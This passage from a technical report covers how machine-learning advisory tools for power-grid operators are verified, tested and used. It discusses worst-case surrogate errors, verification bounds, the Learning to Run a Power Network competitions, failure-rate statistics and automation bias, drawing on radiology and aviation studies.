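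GridSFM does use line data, and it handled longer lines and heavy load better. But when the researchers raised demand 10 percent past the point where any acceptable solution exists, it still produced answers, where a physical solver would have reported a failure. A conventional power flow failed to solve for 40 percent of those answers. When the researchers added one short line, GridSFM's error in generation cost stayed at 1.1 percent, but nearby generators exceeded their reactive limits by 482 percent of their range, up from 23 percent. A test report that gave only the cost error would not have shown these violations.

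Other papers also find that a model's performance on known grids is a poor guide to its performance on new ones. *MxGPS* (2026) calls this "topology overfitting" and reports that the models with the lowest power flow error on their training grids deteriorated most on new grids. In *Towards Generalization of Graph Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025), a model trained only on intact grids kept its cost within 3 percent of the optimum after single outages on two datasets, but on a third the gap reached 6.9 percent for the 118-substation grid. The result depended on how much the new flows differed from the training data.

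For now, a surrogate is best suited to ranking contingencies in the order the solver should check them. Ranking a harmless contingency too high wastes a little time, but the solver may never reach a dangerous one that is ranked too low, so operators still need to run the full list at regular intervals.

### Low average error and the worst case

Developers usually report the average error of a surrogate f over N test cases:

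average error = (1/N) Σ |f(xᵢ) − y(xᵢ)|

where y is the correct answer. An operator who relies on it to approve an action needs to know something else:

worst-case error = max over all x in X of |f(x) − y(x)|

where X is the whole range of conditions in which the control room will use it. The two can be very far apart. If a surrogate is badly wrong once in a thousand cases, its average can look excellent, yet a run of 9,000 contingencies would contain about nine bad answers.

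Parker looked for such cases. He trained a graph neural network for AC power flow on 48,600 examples from the 14-substation grid and confirmed that its average error was about as low as in published results. He then used an optimisation program to search for the smallest change to a training example that would make the network predict an acceptable voltage while the AC equations gave one well below the limit.

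The search succeeded in 64 of 90 attempts. In a typical result, the network predicted a voltage of 0.96 per unit when the true voltage was 0.90, below the 0.94 limit. Most successes required changing only one or two inputs, and in one the program moved a single generator's voltage setting by 0.04. The largest errors were overestimates of low voltages, which is the dangerous direction for a checker.

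Many of the bad cases had generator voltages near 0.94, at the bottom of their permitted range, where a grid may seldom operate. Parker suggests adding more such examples to the training data. He held all demand fixed, so a wider search could well find worse errors. Even if a wider search found no bad cases, that would not prove there are none.

### Proving a bound with neural-network verification

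Neural-network verification tries to provide that proof. The user defines a range of inputs, such as every load between 60 and 100 percent of its nominal value, and a limit that the output must stay within. The verifier calculates what the network could output anywhere in that range, without sampling individual cases.

A toy network shows the method. Suppose it predicts a line's loading, in percent, as

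L = 80 + 40·max(0, x) − 30·max(0, x)

where x is some input between 0 and 1. The true maximum is 90. A simple verifier bounds each part separately: the first term adds between 0 and 40, the second subtracts between 0 and 30, so L lies between 50 and 120. With a limit of 100 the verifier can't decide, because it has combined the largest addition with the smallest subtraction, which never occur together.

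The verifier can then split the range. For x from 0 to 0.5, the upper bound is exactly 100. For x from 0.5 to 1, it is 105, so the verifier splits that half again and gets bounds of 95 and 97.5. The bound on every part is now at most 100, so the limit holds for the whole range. A better verifier would track how both terms depend on x and get a bound of 90 without splitting.

*Fast and Certified Bounding of Security-Constrained DCOPF via Interval Bound Propagation* (2025) distinguishes "incomplete" methods, which produce a valid bound quickly but may not settle the question, from "complete" methods, which keep splitting the range and will settle it given enough time. A widely used verifier, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds with splitting. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, describe it as a general engine for bounding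 nonlinear functions, so it can also handle power flow equations attached to a neural network's output.

Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, applied it to networks that compute the cheapest generator outputs on grids with 57 to 793 substations. One design predicts the voltage everywhere on the grid, and fixed equations convert the voltages into line flows and generator outputs. The researchers trained this design once in the usual way and once with a penalty on the worst violation that a fast verifier could not rule out. The table gives the largest voltage violation, in per unit.

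| Substations | Largest found in 5,000 test cases, worst-case training | Proven bound, ordinary training | Proven bound, worst-case training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 0.00 | 3.44 | 0.13 |
| 118 | 0.02 | 1.32 | 0.38 |
| 300 | 0.08 | 2.73 | 0.37 |
| 793 | 0.05 | 53.0 | 0.35 |

Worst-case training greatly improved what could be proven. It also eliminated line overloads on the smallest grid across the whole input range. But a bound of 0.35 per unit would still allow a voltage of about 0.6 where the limit is 0.94, and nobody could approve an action on that basis. The real worst case lies between the test result and the bound. The 53 per unit in the last row probably reflects the looseness of the calculation more than the behavior of the network.

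When Giraud and colleagues narrowed the range of input loads, the proven violations nearly vanished for a second design, which predicts generator settings directly. With that design, a control room might therefore get a useful certificate for the next hour's forecast even if it can't get one for the whole year. For the design that predicts voltages, the bounds stayed large even for very small ranges.

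Another gap in the certificate's coverage is that the proposed voltages might respect the limits but correspond to noticeably different loads from the ones the operator entered. On the 793-substation grid, the network with worst-case training matched total demand to within 1.3 percent, but errors at individual loads cancelled out in that total. The average match for individual loads was only 84.9 percent, compared with 89.5 percent after ordinary training.

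Certificates also need to cover uncertain line data. *Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features* (2026) lets the values at substations and on lines vary together and reports guarantees for power flow and optimal power flow, with tests on grids of 24, 39 and 118 substations. These guarantees cover robustness, meaning that small changes in the input cannot move the output too far. Accuracy needs a separate check because a stable answer can still be wrong.

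Chevalier and colleagues use a neural network to decide which lines to switch off to reduce wildfire risk, because solving the problem properly on the 118-substation grid takes more than 15 hours. Generators then adjust to keep as many customers supplied as possible. To find the worst case, the researchers searched for the conditions, with demand within 25 percent of normal, in which the neural network's choices would disconnect the most load even after that adjustment.

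For the largest neural networks trained, the search found 2.6 times as much disconnected load as the worst of 100 random samples on the 24-substation grid, and 1.4 times as much on the 118-substation grid. Each search took at most about half a minute. On the 14-substation grid, the search raised most active loads and lowered most reactive ones. An engineer who tests a grid by raising every load would miss this combination.

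This search gives a lower bound, so the true worst case is at least that bad. A verifier gives an upper bound, which the true worst case cannot exceed. A buyer should ask for both bounds and the input range they cover, because a narrow gap between the bounds is much better evidence than either number alone. Neither bound covers a grid with a different set of lines unless the developers included those changes in the range.

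### Rejecting, correcting and training

The simplest response to a failed check is to reject the action. A filter runs every candidate through the solver and recommends only those that pass. It works with any source of advice, engineers can audit its rules, and a rejected action can stay visible with the reason beside it. The imitation-learning results from TenneT's researchers showed that rejecting harmful suggestions after a quick simulation can improve an agent considerably. But a filter can't generate a better action. If every candidate fails, the operator has no advice and possibly only minutes to act, so the assistant needs a conventional fallback such as redispatch.

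Correction looks for the nearest action that would pass. If u is the proposed set of generator outputs, the program finds the u′ that minimises

‖u′ − u‖² subject to every limit holding at u′

*Optimization Learning* (Van Hentenryck, 2025) builds such "repair" steps into trained models so that they return feasible solutions, and calls the result trustworthy by design. *GridSFM* (2026) can either project its answer onto the limits or give it to a conventional solver as a starting guess. In the second case, the solver provides the guarantee, but only if it reaches a solution. Jolotia and Pareek note a published case on a 10,000-substation grid in which a solver that started from GridSFM's answer never reached a solution.

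Correction suits quantities that can change gradually. Giraud and colleagues note that software can hold a generator's setting within its limits, but no one can set a line flow or most voltages directly. Correcting a generator's setting also has side effects. If a plan sets a 500 MW unit to 520 MW, capping it leaves 20 MW for other units to supply, which changes flows across the grid.

When a recommendation involves switches, the "nearest" correction depends on how distance is measured. In the three-line example, one correction leaves the line open and reduces the transfer by 400 MW. Another keeps the line closed and needs no redispatch for these lines, but abandons the assistant's plan. The first is nearer if we count switch changes, and the second is nearer if we count megawatts. A correction can also satisfy every limit by disconnecting customers, which Chevalier and colleagues allowed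 in their redispatch step. The operator should see the original action, the corrected one and the cost of the difference.

Building the limits into training adds no computing time when the assistant is in use and makes good candidates more likely, but it cannot replace the other two approaches. Giraud and colleagues penalised the average of the worst-case violations. On the 118-substation grid, this brought violations of more than 70 percent of generator limits to within half a percent of capacity, but one generator could still exceed its limit by nearly 11 percent. Training on the largest grid took 28 hours instead of 20, and a permanent change to the grid could require retraining.

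The three methods can be combined if the filter makes the final decision. Training improves the candidate actions, correction fixes some that narrowly fail, and the filter then reruns every check on each corrected action. The filter's solver should be separate from the software that proposed or corrected the action, because two programs with the same faulty code will produce the same wrong result, as happened in Trashchenkov's benchmark.

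### When the grid model is wrong

A separate solver doesn't help if both programs use the same incorrect model of the grid. Anderson and colleagues stress that contingency analysis is accurate only if the model has the right impedances, switch positions and generator outputs. Every check in this section, from the AC power flow to a mathematical proof about a neural network, tests the modelled grid, so its result may not hold for the real grid if the model is wrong.

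On a quiet night, the three lines carry 480 MW in total, and an assistant advises opening one for maintenance. The other two would then carry 240 MW each, and if one failed, the last would carry all 480 MW, within its limit of 500 MW. The action passes every check, but it would also pass if one of those two lines were already out of service because a crew had opened a switch by hand and nobody had updated the model.

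After the operator follows the advice, a single line is left carrying 480 MW. This is 96 percent of its limit, so no thermal alarm sounds. Although the calculation was correct, the real grid is no longer secure, because losing that line would cut the whole path.

Only evidence from outside the model can reveal this. Operators already use simple tests like this. A line with no flow suggests an open breaker, and the power entering a substation should equal the power leaving it. Before the switching, the model in this example would show 160 MW on each of three lines, while the meters would show 240, 240 and zero. An assistant can compare the two before it gives advice and withhold the advice if they don't match. It can compare them again after each switching step, but by then the operator may already have opened the wrong line.

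## Testing the software before operators use it

Comparing meter readings with the grid model can stop a single piece of bad advice, but a buyer also needs to know how often the assistant gives bad advice and how much harm that advice would do. To find out, testers have to run the assistant on many cases whose outcomes they can calculate. The score depends heavily on which cases they choose.

### Building a test set

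| Cases | How to produce them | What they can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary days | Replay recorded days, most of them without an overload | Needless advice and needless switching |
| Historical disturbances | Start from the snapshot just before a real event | Advice that would have made the event worse |
| Planned outages | Apply the maintenance schedule to the grid model | Advice that relies on a line under repair |
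| Rare combinations | Join events that occur separately in the records, such as a storm outage and an evening peak with little wind | Actions that leave no margin |
| Missing and wrong measurements | Delete, freeze or shift meter readings | Confident advice from a false picture of the grid |
| New grid layouts | Keep some outages and substation arrangements out of training | Advice that works only on familiar layouts |

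Testing on historical cases requires a simulator as well as a recording. Once the assistant recommends an action the operators did not take, the recorded flows no longer apply and the simulator must calculate what would have happened next. Testers should add measurement errors to the raw readings, before state estimation, because the estimator removes some errors and spreads others to neighbouring values.

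Test cases also have to differ from training cases. Grid data often come in five-minute steps, and neighbouring steps are nearly identical. If developers pick 80 percent of the steps at random for training, a test step has a 96 percent chance (1 − 0.2²) of having at least one immediate neighbour in the training data. The assistant can then score well by memorising. Developers can instead train on data up to a certain date, skip a week or two, and test on what follows. They can also keep every example of certain outages out of training, to test the assistant on grid layouts it hasn't seen.

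De Jong and colleagues split their data from the 14-substation grid in a similar way. They assigned each of 1,000 simulated four-week periods entirely to training, tuning or testing, and held back the outages of two lines. On grids with familiar outages or none, their best network matched the expert program in 78.5 percent of test cases. It did so in 95.3 percent of cases when the grid was in its default topology, with no split substations, and in 64.1 percent when at least one substation was split. Almost half the test cases had the default topology, which raised the average well above the network's accuracy on the layouts that a topology assistant creates. The researchers also left out days that the expert program had failed to complete, which removed some of the hardest cases from these accuracy figures.

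### The Learning to Run a Power Network competitions

Much of the public evidence about trained agents comes from Learning to Run a Power Network, a series of competitions that RTE launched in 2019. Teams train an agent in a simulator and submit it, and the organisers run it on hidden scenarios. The first competition used 10 hidden scenarios, according to *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019). *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (Van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) describes how later competitions grew harder.

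| Competition | Substations | Main difficulty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 14 | Topology changes only | Reinforcement learning did best |
| Spring 2020 | 36 | Planned maintenance, about 65,000 actions | A graph neural network agent won |
| Later in 2020, robustness track | 36 | An opponent disconnects lines | Baidu won with 59.26 points |
| Later in 2020, adaptability track | 118 | Unfamiliar mixes of generation | Baidu won with 51.06 points |
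| 2021 | 36 | Line attacks, and points for asking for help in time | The two best agents each finished 16 of 24 scenarios |
| 2022 | 118 | Batteries and almost no fossil generation | enliteAI won |
| 2023 | 118 | A rerun of 2022 | A trained agent combined with a conventional optimiser won |

*Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the scoring for the two 2020 tracks. Each agent had to run the grid for 24 weeks, two from each month. For each week, it received −100 points for an immediate blackout, 0 for doing as well as an agent that takes no action, 80 for reaching the end, and up to 20 more for cutting operating costs, though no agent earned any of those 20 points.

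Baidu's team had no background in power systems and won both tracks. Still, in the robustness track there were 9 weeks out of 24 that no agent finished, almost all of them in winter, when demand is higher. In the adaptability track there were 7 weeks that no agent finished, all with high shares of renewable energy. Some had 32 percent renewables, slightly more than the 10 to 30 percent in the training data.

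The results are weaker evidence for machine learning than the list of winners suggests. The program that came second in the adaptability track used no machine learning. It tried 200 topology changes in the simulator and scored 49.32, less than two points behind Baidu. The second- and third-place agents in 2022 also used no machine learning. The top ten teams in each 2020 track all simulated possible actions before choosing one.

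The competitions also show why the final test cases need to stay hidden. In 2020, teams could submit agents repeatedly and see their scores on a validation set. One team tuned its agent too closely to that set and lost 10 points on the final one. For the 2023 competition, the organisers ran each team's last successful model only once on the private dataset, according to CodaLab's *L2RPN Delft 2023* (2023). A buyer should apply the same rule. A failed test case that developers have used to repair the software becomes development data, so the next final test needs new cases.

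### What a survived week proves

An agent that completes a simulated week has found a series of permitted actions that kept every customer supplied for 2,016 five-minute steps. The simulator checks each step with an AC power flow, so completing the week is evidence that the grid had enough flexibility and that the agent could find it.

Voltage control and balancing generation with demand are part of the operator's job, but the simulator handles both, as Van der Sar and colleagues note. The agent also sees the complete state of the grid, whereas in a control room that state has to be reconstructed from imperfect measurements. By default, the agent can change only one substation and one line per step, which is partly realistic but leaves out crews, phone calls and approvals.

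The basic rules also omit the N-1 rule, so a grid that would collapse after the next failure counts as a success if that failure never happens. Adding an opponent makes the test stricter, but disconnecting one line tests only one contingency at one moment, while a contingency analysis tests every contingency on a list.

*Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (Serré, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2022) describes a competition score that adds up energy losses, the cost of the agent's actions and the cost of any blackout. The blackout cost is the electricity still to be supplied in the scenario multiplied by the current market price, so a blackout early in the scenario costs far more than the same blackout near the end. This makes sense for ranking agents by how long they keep the grid running. But a hospital without power loses much more than the market price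 of its electricity, so a transmission system operator would need its own measure of harm.

### Robustness tests

The opponent in the 2020 robustness track disconnected one of the most heavily loaded lines at random times, and the agent had to wait a few hours before reconnecting it. *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems* (2020) compares agents from that track with a strong agent from the earlier competition, which had no opponent. The older agent's score dropped much more when an opponent attacked lines. The newer agents also beat it when there were no attacks, so training against an opponent did not seem to worsen their performance in normal conditions. But different teams built these agents, so other improvements may explain part of the gap.

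An opponent tests only the failures its designers allow. The opponent in the 2022 competition attacked only lines from a fixed set. A buyer should vary which lines the opponent can attack and when, and include two line losses close together, as a storm might cause.

De Jong and colleagues tested agents with and without unexpected outages. To create the outages, an opponent disconnected a random line for four hours, twice a day. The results for the two expert programs show that testing only on an intact grid can miss a lot.

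| Program | Days completed, intact grid | Days completed, random outages |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 59.8% | 46.6% |
| Greedy expert: lowest loading now | 99.7% | 81.8% |
| N-1 expert: lowest loading after a further loss | 100% | 92.4% |

The two experts look almost equally good on the intact grid, but with outages the greedy expert fails on more than twice as many days as the N-1 expert. These outages also appeared in the networks' training data, so they were not an especially unusual test.

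Testing with wrong forecasts can expose another weakness. Fuxjäger and colleagues made topology plans from one forecast and replayed them with different wind. They first raised or lowered all wind output by 10 percent, then raised it by 25 percent in one half of the grid while lowering it by 25 percent in the other. More than 75 percent of the actions still reduced congestion compared with doing nothing, but a small share made it much worse, with overloads that the researchers call potentially disastrous. An operator would need to know which actions were harmful before carrying them out.

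In tests of surrogate models from 2025 and 2026, Jolotia and Pareek found large errors after changing the lines, and Parker's search found dangerous voltage errors in a network whose average error was low. A test plan for a complete assistant should include both methods, because a fault in one component can lead the assistant to give bad advice.

### Why 300 clean cases are not enough

Suppose an assistant gives no harmful advice in 300 independent cases that represent the conditions in which operators will use it. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^300. Setting this to 5 percent gives the 95 percent upper bound:

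p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

The test is therefore compatible with a failure rate of about 1 percent. At that rate, an operator who asks for advice 20 times a day would receive harmful advice about once every five days. When none of the n test cases fails, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. Lowering that bound to one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases without a failure. A single failure among the 300 cases would raise the bound to about 1.6 percent.

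Related cases weaken even this bound. The evaluation in *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* has 520 episodes, but they consist of 52 weeks, each repeated with ten different random sequences of line failures. The repeats share the same weather, demand and planned generation. If n cases come in groups of m, and ρ is the correlation between results within a group, they carry roughly as much information as

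n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent cases. Imagine an agent that survives all 520 episodes, which enliteAI's did not.

| Correlation within each week | Equivalent independent cases | Upper bound on failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 520 | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 95 | 3.1% |
| 1 | 52 | 5.6% |

Testers cannot estimate ρ from a test without failures, so a cautious tester would count weeks instead of episodes. Even then, all 52 weeks belong to one simulated year on one grid. The bound does not apply to a different grid, and the count starts again when developers retrain the assistant.

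Random sampling is also an inefficient way to find rare failures. Suppose that two lines are out of service on 1 percent of days, and that the assistant gives harmful advice on a fifth of those days and never otherwise. Its overall failure rate is 0.2 percent. A random sample of 300 days would contain about three days with two lines out, and the test would have a 55 percent chance of finding no failures. If testers instead chose 100 days with two lines out, they would expect about 20 failures.

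A targeted search changes demand, outages and measurements step by step towards whatever makes the advice worse. Chevalier and colleagues found much larger losses of supply this way than random sampling had. Developers can use the search to learn what to repair, but not how often a failure will occur, because the testers chose the cases for being difficult. Testers therefore need to report separate results for the random sample and the targeted search unless they know how common each kind of condition is, as with the 1 percent of days in this example.

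### Testing alongside other people's decisions

An assistant can pass all of these tests and still cause trouble when others react to it. RAND's article on AI and the grid reported a decline of this kind in simulations, but the working paper behind it, *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelly and colleagues, 2025), models only a game between power generators and load aggregators, which supply power to groups of consumers. None of the players is an operator in a transmission control room.

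Each generator chooses an output P and receives the payoff

−(αP² + βP) − λ · |mismatch|

The term in brackets is its generating cost, and the mismatch is the gap between total generation and total demand including losses. The large penalty λ gives every player a reason to keep generation and demand in balance. Aggregators face the same penalty but gain from supplying more power. The performance of the whole system is the aggregators' benefits minus the generators' costs and the penalty.

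At each turn, one random player may change its decision, unless a communication fault has cut it off. It picks action a with probability

exp(T·u(a)) / Σ exp(T·u(a′))

where u is the payoff, T sets how strongly the player favours the best action, and the sum covers every action open to that player. Bad choices are therefore unlikely but possible. Players with AI can choose any feasible action, while players without it can choose only actions close to their current one.

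Tapia and colleagues ran 50 simulations of 1,000 turns each with 1, 3, 6, 10 and 12 AI players of each type. Performance rose and stayed high with one or three players of each type, but with more, a growing number of runs drifted towards a much worse state. The paper gives no exact threshold, since it reports the drift from six players upwards but describes six as stable in another passage. The researchers also separately tested faster decisions, more reliable communications and a stronger preference for the best action, and none of these produced the decline.

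The wider choice of actions caused this. A rare mistake by an AI player could be so large that the next players, limited to small steps, could not make up for it. RAND's article describes operators without AI as confused by the others' moves, but the model does not include this confusion.

This is weak evidence about real control rooms. The model has no overloaded lines or cascades, the paper has not had formal peer review, and the researchers could not fully reproduce the published model they built on. They present their findings as a reason for further research.

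The underlying problem is easy to reproduce with power flows, though. Suppose two neighbouring control areas each have an overload of their own and share a line with 150 MW to spare. Each area's assistant recommends a topology change that moves 100 MW onto the shared line. Either change passes every check if the other area stays as it is, but together they overload the line by 50 MW.

To catch this, testers can run an assistant for each area in the same simulation and let both act before either receives the other's new grid state. They should also simulate operators who reject the advice, carry out only part of a plan or act ten minutes late.

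Using different assistants in the two areas may help less than it seems. In the 2021 competition, the two best agents each failed 8 of 24 scenarios, and *Learning to run a power network with trust* (2021) reports that 7 of those scenarios were the same. If their failures had been unrelated, they would have shared between 2 and 3 on average. According to Van der Sar and colleagues, the winner apparently used Baidu's trained network, while the runner-up used a simple search through 208 actions, so even different methods can fail under the same conditions.

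### A minimum test report

A buyer should ask for test results from the exact version of the software that will run in the control room, with the dates and grid layouts of the test cases. The developers should list every failure and the harm it would have caused, because the assistant with fewer failures can still do more harm. Suppose assistant A fails in 20 of 1,000 cases, each time causing 50 megawatt-hours of unnecessary redispatch, while assistant B fails in two, each time cutting off 500 megawatt-hours of supply. If the transmission system operator considers a lost megawatt-hour 100 times as bad as a redispatched one, A has a harm score of 1,000 and B has one of 100,000. The developers should also report the worst single case, because a total can hide it.

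Tests must compare the software with current practice using the same cases and the same information. On de Jong and colleagues' intact grid, an agent that did nothing completed 60 percent of days, so that figure alone does not show that an assistant helps. Useful comparisons include redispatch alone, a conventional search with the same time limit, and the actions that operators chose in the recorded cases. Marot, Donnot and colleagues describe some of the Baidu agent's moves as seemingly superhuman, but the competition score measures improvement over doing nothing, not over an operator.

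Testers should measure response time from when the measurements arrive to when checked advice appears on the screen. The slowest 1 percent of responses matter more than the average, especially if they occur when many alarms arrive at once. Advice that comes too late for the operator to check and carry out should count as a failure.

If the assistant displays its confidence, testers need to check that it is calibrated, meaning that about 90 percent of the recommendations shown with 90 percent confidence work. They should check this separately for each kind of case. In de Jong and colleagues' test, a network that always showed 78 percent confidence of matching the expert would have looked well calibrated overall. But its confidence would have been too low on the default topology, where it matched the expert 95 percent of the time, and too high with split substations, where it matched 64 percent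 of the time.

Finally, the test needs cases in which the assistant should give no advice. These include a state estimator that has not converged, meters that contradict the grid model, a grid layout outside the tested range, and a problem for which every candidate action fails its checks. Any recommendation in such a case counts as a failure, even if it happens to work. The test report also has to state how often the assistant declined to give advice and in which cases. An assistant that fails in 4 of the 800 cases where it gives advice has a failure rate of 0.5 percent, but if it declined another 200 cases, including all the emergencies, the test has not shown that it can give sound advice in an emergency.

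## Designing against over-reliance and neglect

Software tests can measure how often an assistant gives bad advice, but bad advice affects the grid only if an operator acts on it. An assistant can also cause harm by failing to report a problem, if operators have come to expect a warning. Following bad advice and missing an unreported problem both fall under automation bias when the operator had evidence available that contradicted the assistant.

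Psychologists call it a commission error when someone acts on wrong advice, and an omission error when someone misses a problem that the machine didn't report. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on automated hiring advice, quotes a definition that covers both. In the Logan–Sprigg case, an operator who disconnects too many customers on the assistant's recommendation makes a commission error. One who never looks at the voltage at Holsto, because the assistant created no task for it, makes an omission error.

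Omission errors are harder to prevent, because when the assistant says nothing, the operator has nothing to test in study mode. To catch one, the operator would have to go through the whole contingency list, which is the work the assistant was supposed to save.

Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes an experiment by the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues, in which 80 students flew a basic flight simulator, half of them with an automated aid. When the aid was at fault, the students who had it responded far less reliably than those who had only the instruments. *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?* compares how people handled the same events with and without an aid, and concludes that the aid itself, rather than a general tendency to be complacent, caused the omission errors. The aid also modestly improved performance on the events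 it handled correctly, so removing it would have lost that benefit.

### Why careful people stop checking

Operators have other work to do while an assistant is running. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier studies, finds that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. Time pressure adds to the problem because accepting the assistant's answer is quicker than checking it. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) uses a psychological model in which people examine information thoroughly if they have time and motivation, and otherwise fall back on shortcuts.

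An assistant's good past performance makes over-reliance worse. Suppose it is wrong once in 1,000 recommendations and each check takes five minutes. Finding one error then takes about 83 hours of checking. An operator who skips the checks will still get correct advice 999 times out of 1,000, so each check seems a waste of time. This is why Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, study the first failure after a long run of correct automation, testing wrong advice and missing advice separately.

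Telling operators to pay attention does not solve the problem. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't watch effectively for a rare event for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

The way an assistant presents its advice may also affect how much operators rely on it. Kupfer and colleagues cite evidence that placing advice prominently on the screen affects automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, raises the concern that a language model's fluent, assured wording conveys more confidence than its answer deserves. The studies it covers did not test this directly.

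People may not realise they have skipped a check. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots of aircraft with computerised displays and found that they were likely to "remember" expected signals that had not appeared. After an incident, investigators therefore need a recording of what the assistant displayed as well as the operator's account.

### Ignoring good advice

Parasuraman and Riley call over-reliance on automation "misuse" and neglect of it "disuse". False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and even an accurate detector produces many of them if the problem it is built to detect is rare.

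Suppose an assistant checks for a developing emergency every five minutes, and 1 in every 1,000 checks coincides with one. It detects 99 percent of the emergencies and raises a false alarm in 1 percent of the other checks. In 100,000 checks, or nearly a year, it would raise 99 real alarms and 999 false ones. Operators would get about three alarms a day, and only one in eleven would be real. They would have good reason to respond less quickly, even though the vendor could truthfully advertise 99 percent accuracy.

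People can also reject good advice because it comes from a machine. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a statement from five radiology societies, warns of this "algorithmic aversion" alongside automation bias. A grid operator who ignores a sound topology change may pay for redispatch instead, or run out of time for the change to work.

Whether more scepticism helps depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose 990 of 1,000 recommendations are right. A crew that follows all of them acts on ten wrong ones. A sceptical crew rejects eight of those ten, but also rejects 198 right ones. If rejecting a right recommendation does one unit of harm and acting on a wrong one does 100, the sceptical crew's errors do 398 units of harm and the trusting crew's do 1,000. If acting on a wrong one does only ten units, the sceptical crew does worse, at 218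 units against 100. The aim is therefore appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, and a design that only makes operators more suspicious does not achieve this.

### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about process plants, though her paper mentions electric power networks in its opening lines. Designers who consider operators unreliable automate as much as they can and leave people with the tasks nobody knew how to automate. The operator then has to take over when something unusual has gone wrong. This requires more skill than usual, but automation has removed the everyday work that would have maintained that skill.

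Bainbridge describes several things that operators lose under automation. Physical control skills deteriorate without use. Knowledge of how the process behaves becomes harder to recall when it is rarely used, and classroom teaching is a poor substitute because this knowledge develops through use and feedback. Operators also lose their picture of the current situation. In manually controlled plants, operators came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who suddenly takes over from an automatic system has no such preparation.

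Suppose a grid operator used to relieve 200 overloads a year, and an assistant now finds a good remedy for 190 of them. The operator still has to solve the other ten, in which every suggestion fails its checks or the grid model is wrong. These come up less than once a month, and the operator no longer learns how power moves when a line opens by working through the 190 ordinary cases. Experts who choose actions by recognising similarities to past situations, as Klein describes, would have fewer past situations to draw on.

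A trial with experienced operators could succeed even if the same assistant would leave new recruits badly prepared. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her time were "riding on" the skills of operators who had previously worked manually, and that later generations could not be expected to have those skills.

She argues that people cannot check in real time whether a computer is making better decisions than they could, but this part of her argument applies less to switching advice. A simulator can test a switching plan, so a grid operator does not need to repeat the search that produced it. The operator still has to judge whether the plan is acceptable and know what to do if it isn't.

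Marot and colleagues rank over-reliance and loss of skill among the most damaging risks for control rooms, and they recommend regular training and manual problem-solving. Their advice to start by using assistants for routine tasks makes sense for copying data between screens, but is riskier for ordinary overloads, which are routine for experts but give beginners useful practice. In *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, a design thesis carried out at TenneT, Koster (2025) likewise aims for tools that improve operators' abilities over time instead of deskilling them.

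Both works offer warnings and design goals, but neither measures whether grid operators lose skill after using an assistant. Few assistants have been in service long enough for anyone to find out. Bainbridge's paper relies mostly on general findings about memory and practice, and on comparisons of experienced and inexperienced process operators.

More direct evidence of skill loss comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres began using it. Doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of these patients before and 22.4 percent after. The study was observational, so differences between the patients or in working conditions may explain part of the drop. A transmission system operator could look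 for skill loss in the same way, by measuring unaided performance before introducing the assistant and again some months later.

### Experiments with radiologists and recruiters

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to assign breast X-rays to standard diagnostic categories, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

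| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misread more than half of the wrongly labelled cases. Everyone read with suggestions, so the gap reflects both the benefit of right suggestions and the harm of wrong ones. An error rate of 12 in 40 is also much higher than a buyer should accept. A smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, found a stronger benefit from experience. When the AI marked aneurysms that were not there, inexperienced readers rated 7 of 30 readings as unremarkable, down from 19 of 30 without the AI. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable both with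 and without it.

*Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) included readings without AI. Six radiologists examined the same 90 chest X-rays four times, at least a month apart, and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up scan. The researchers chose the "AI" results themselves and made 12 of them wrong. They excluded one radiologist from the analysis for doubting the cover story. The table shows errors on those 12 images only.

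| Condition | Cancers missed when the AI result was wrongly "normal" | Needless follow-ups when it was wrongly "abnormal" |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result kept in the patient's file | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept, suspicious areas outlined | 20.7% | 80.5% |

The left-hand column is based on five radiologists and four images, or 20 readings per condition, so the exact percentages are very uncertain. But the same radiologists made more mistakes on the same images when they saw a wrong AI result, and were more accurate when the AI was right.

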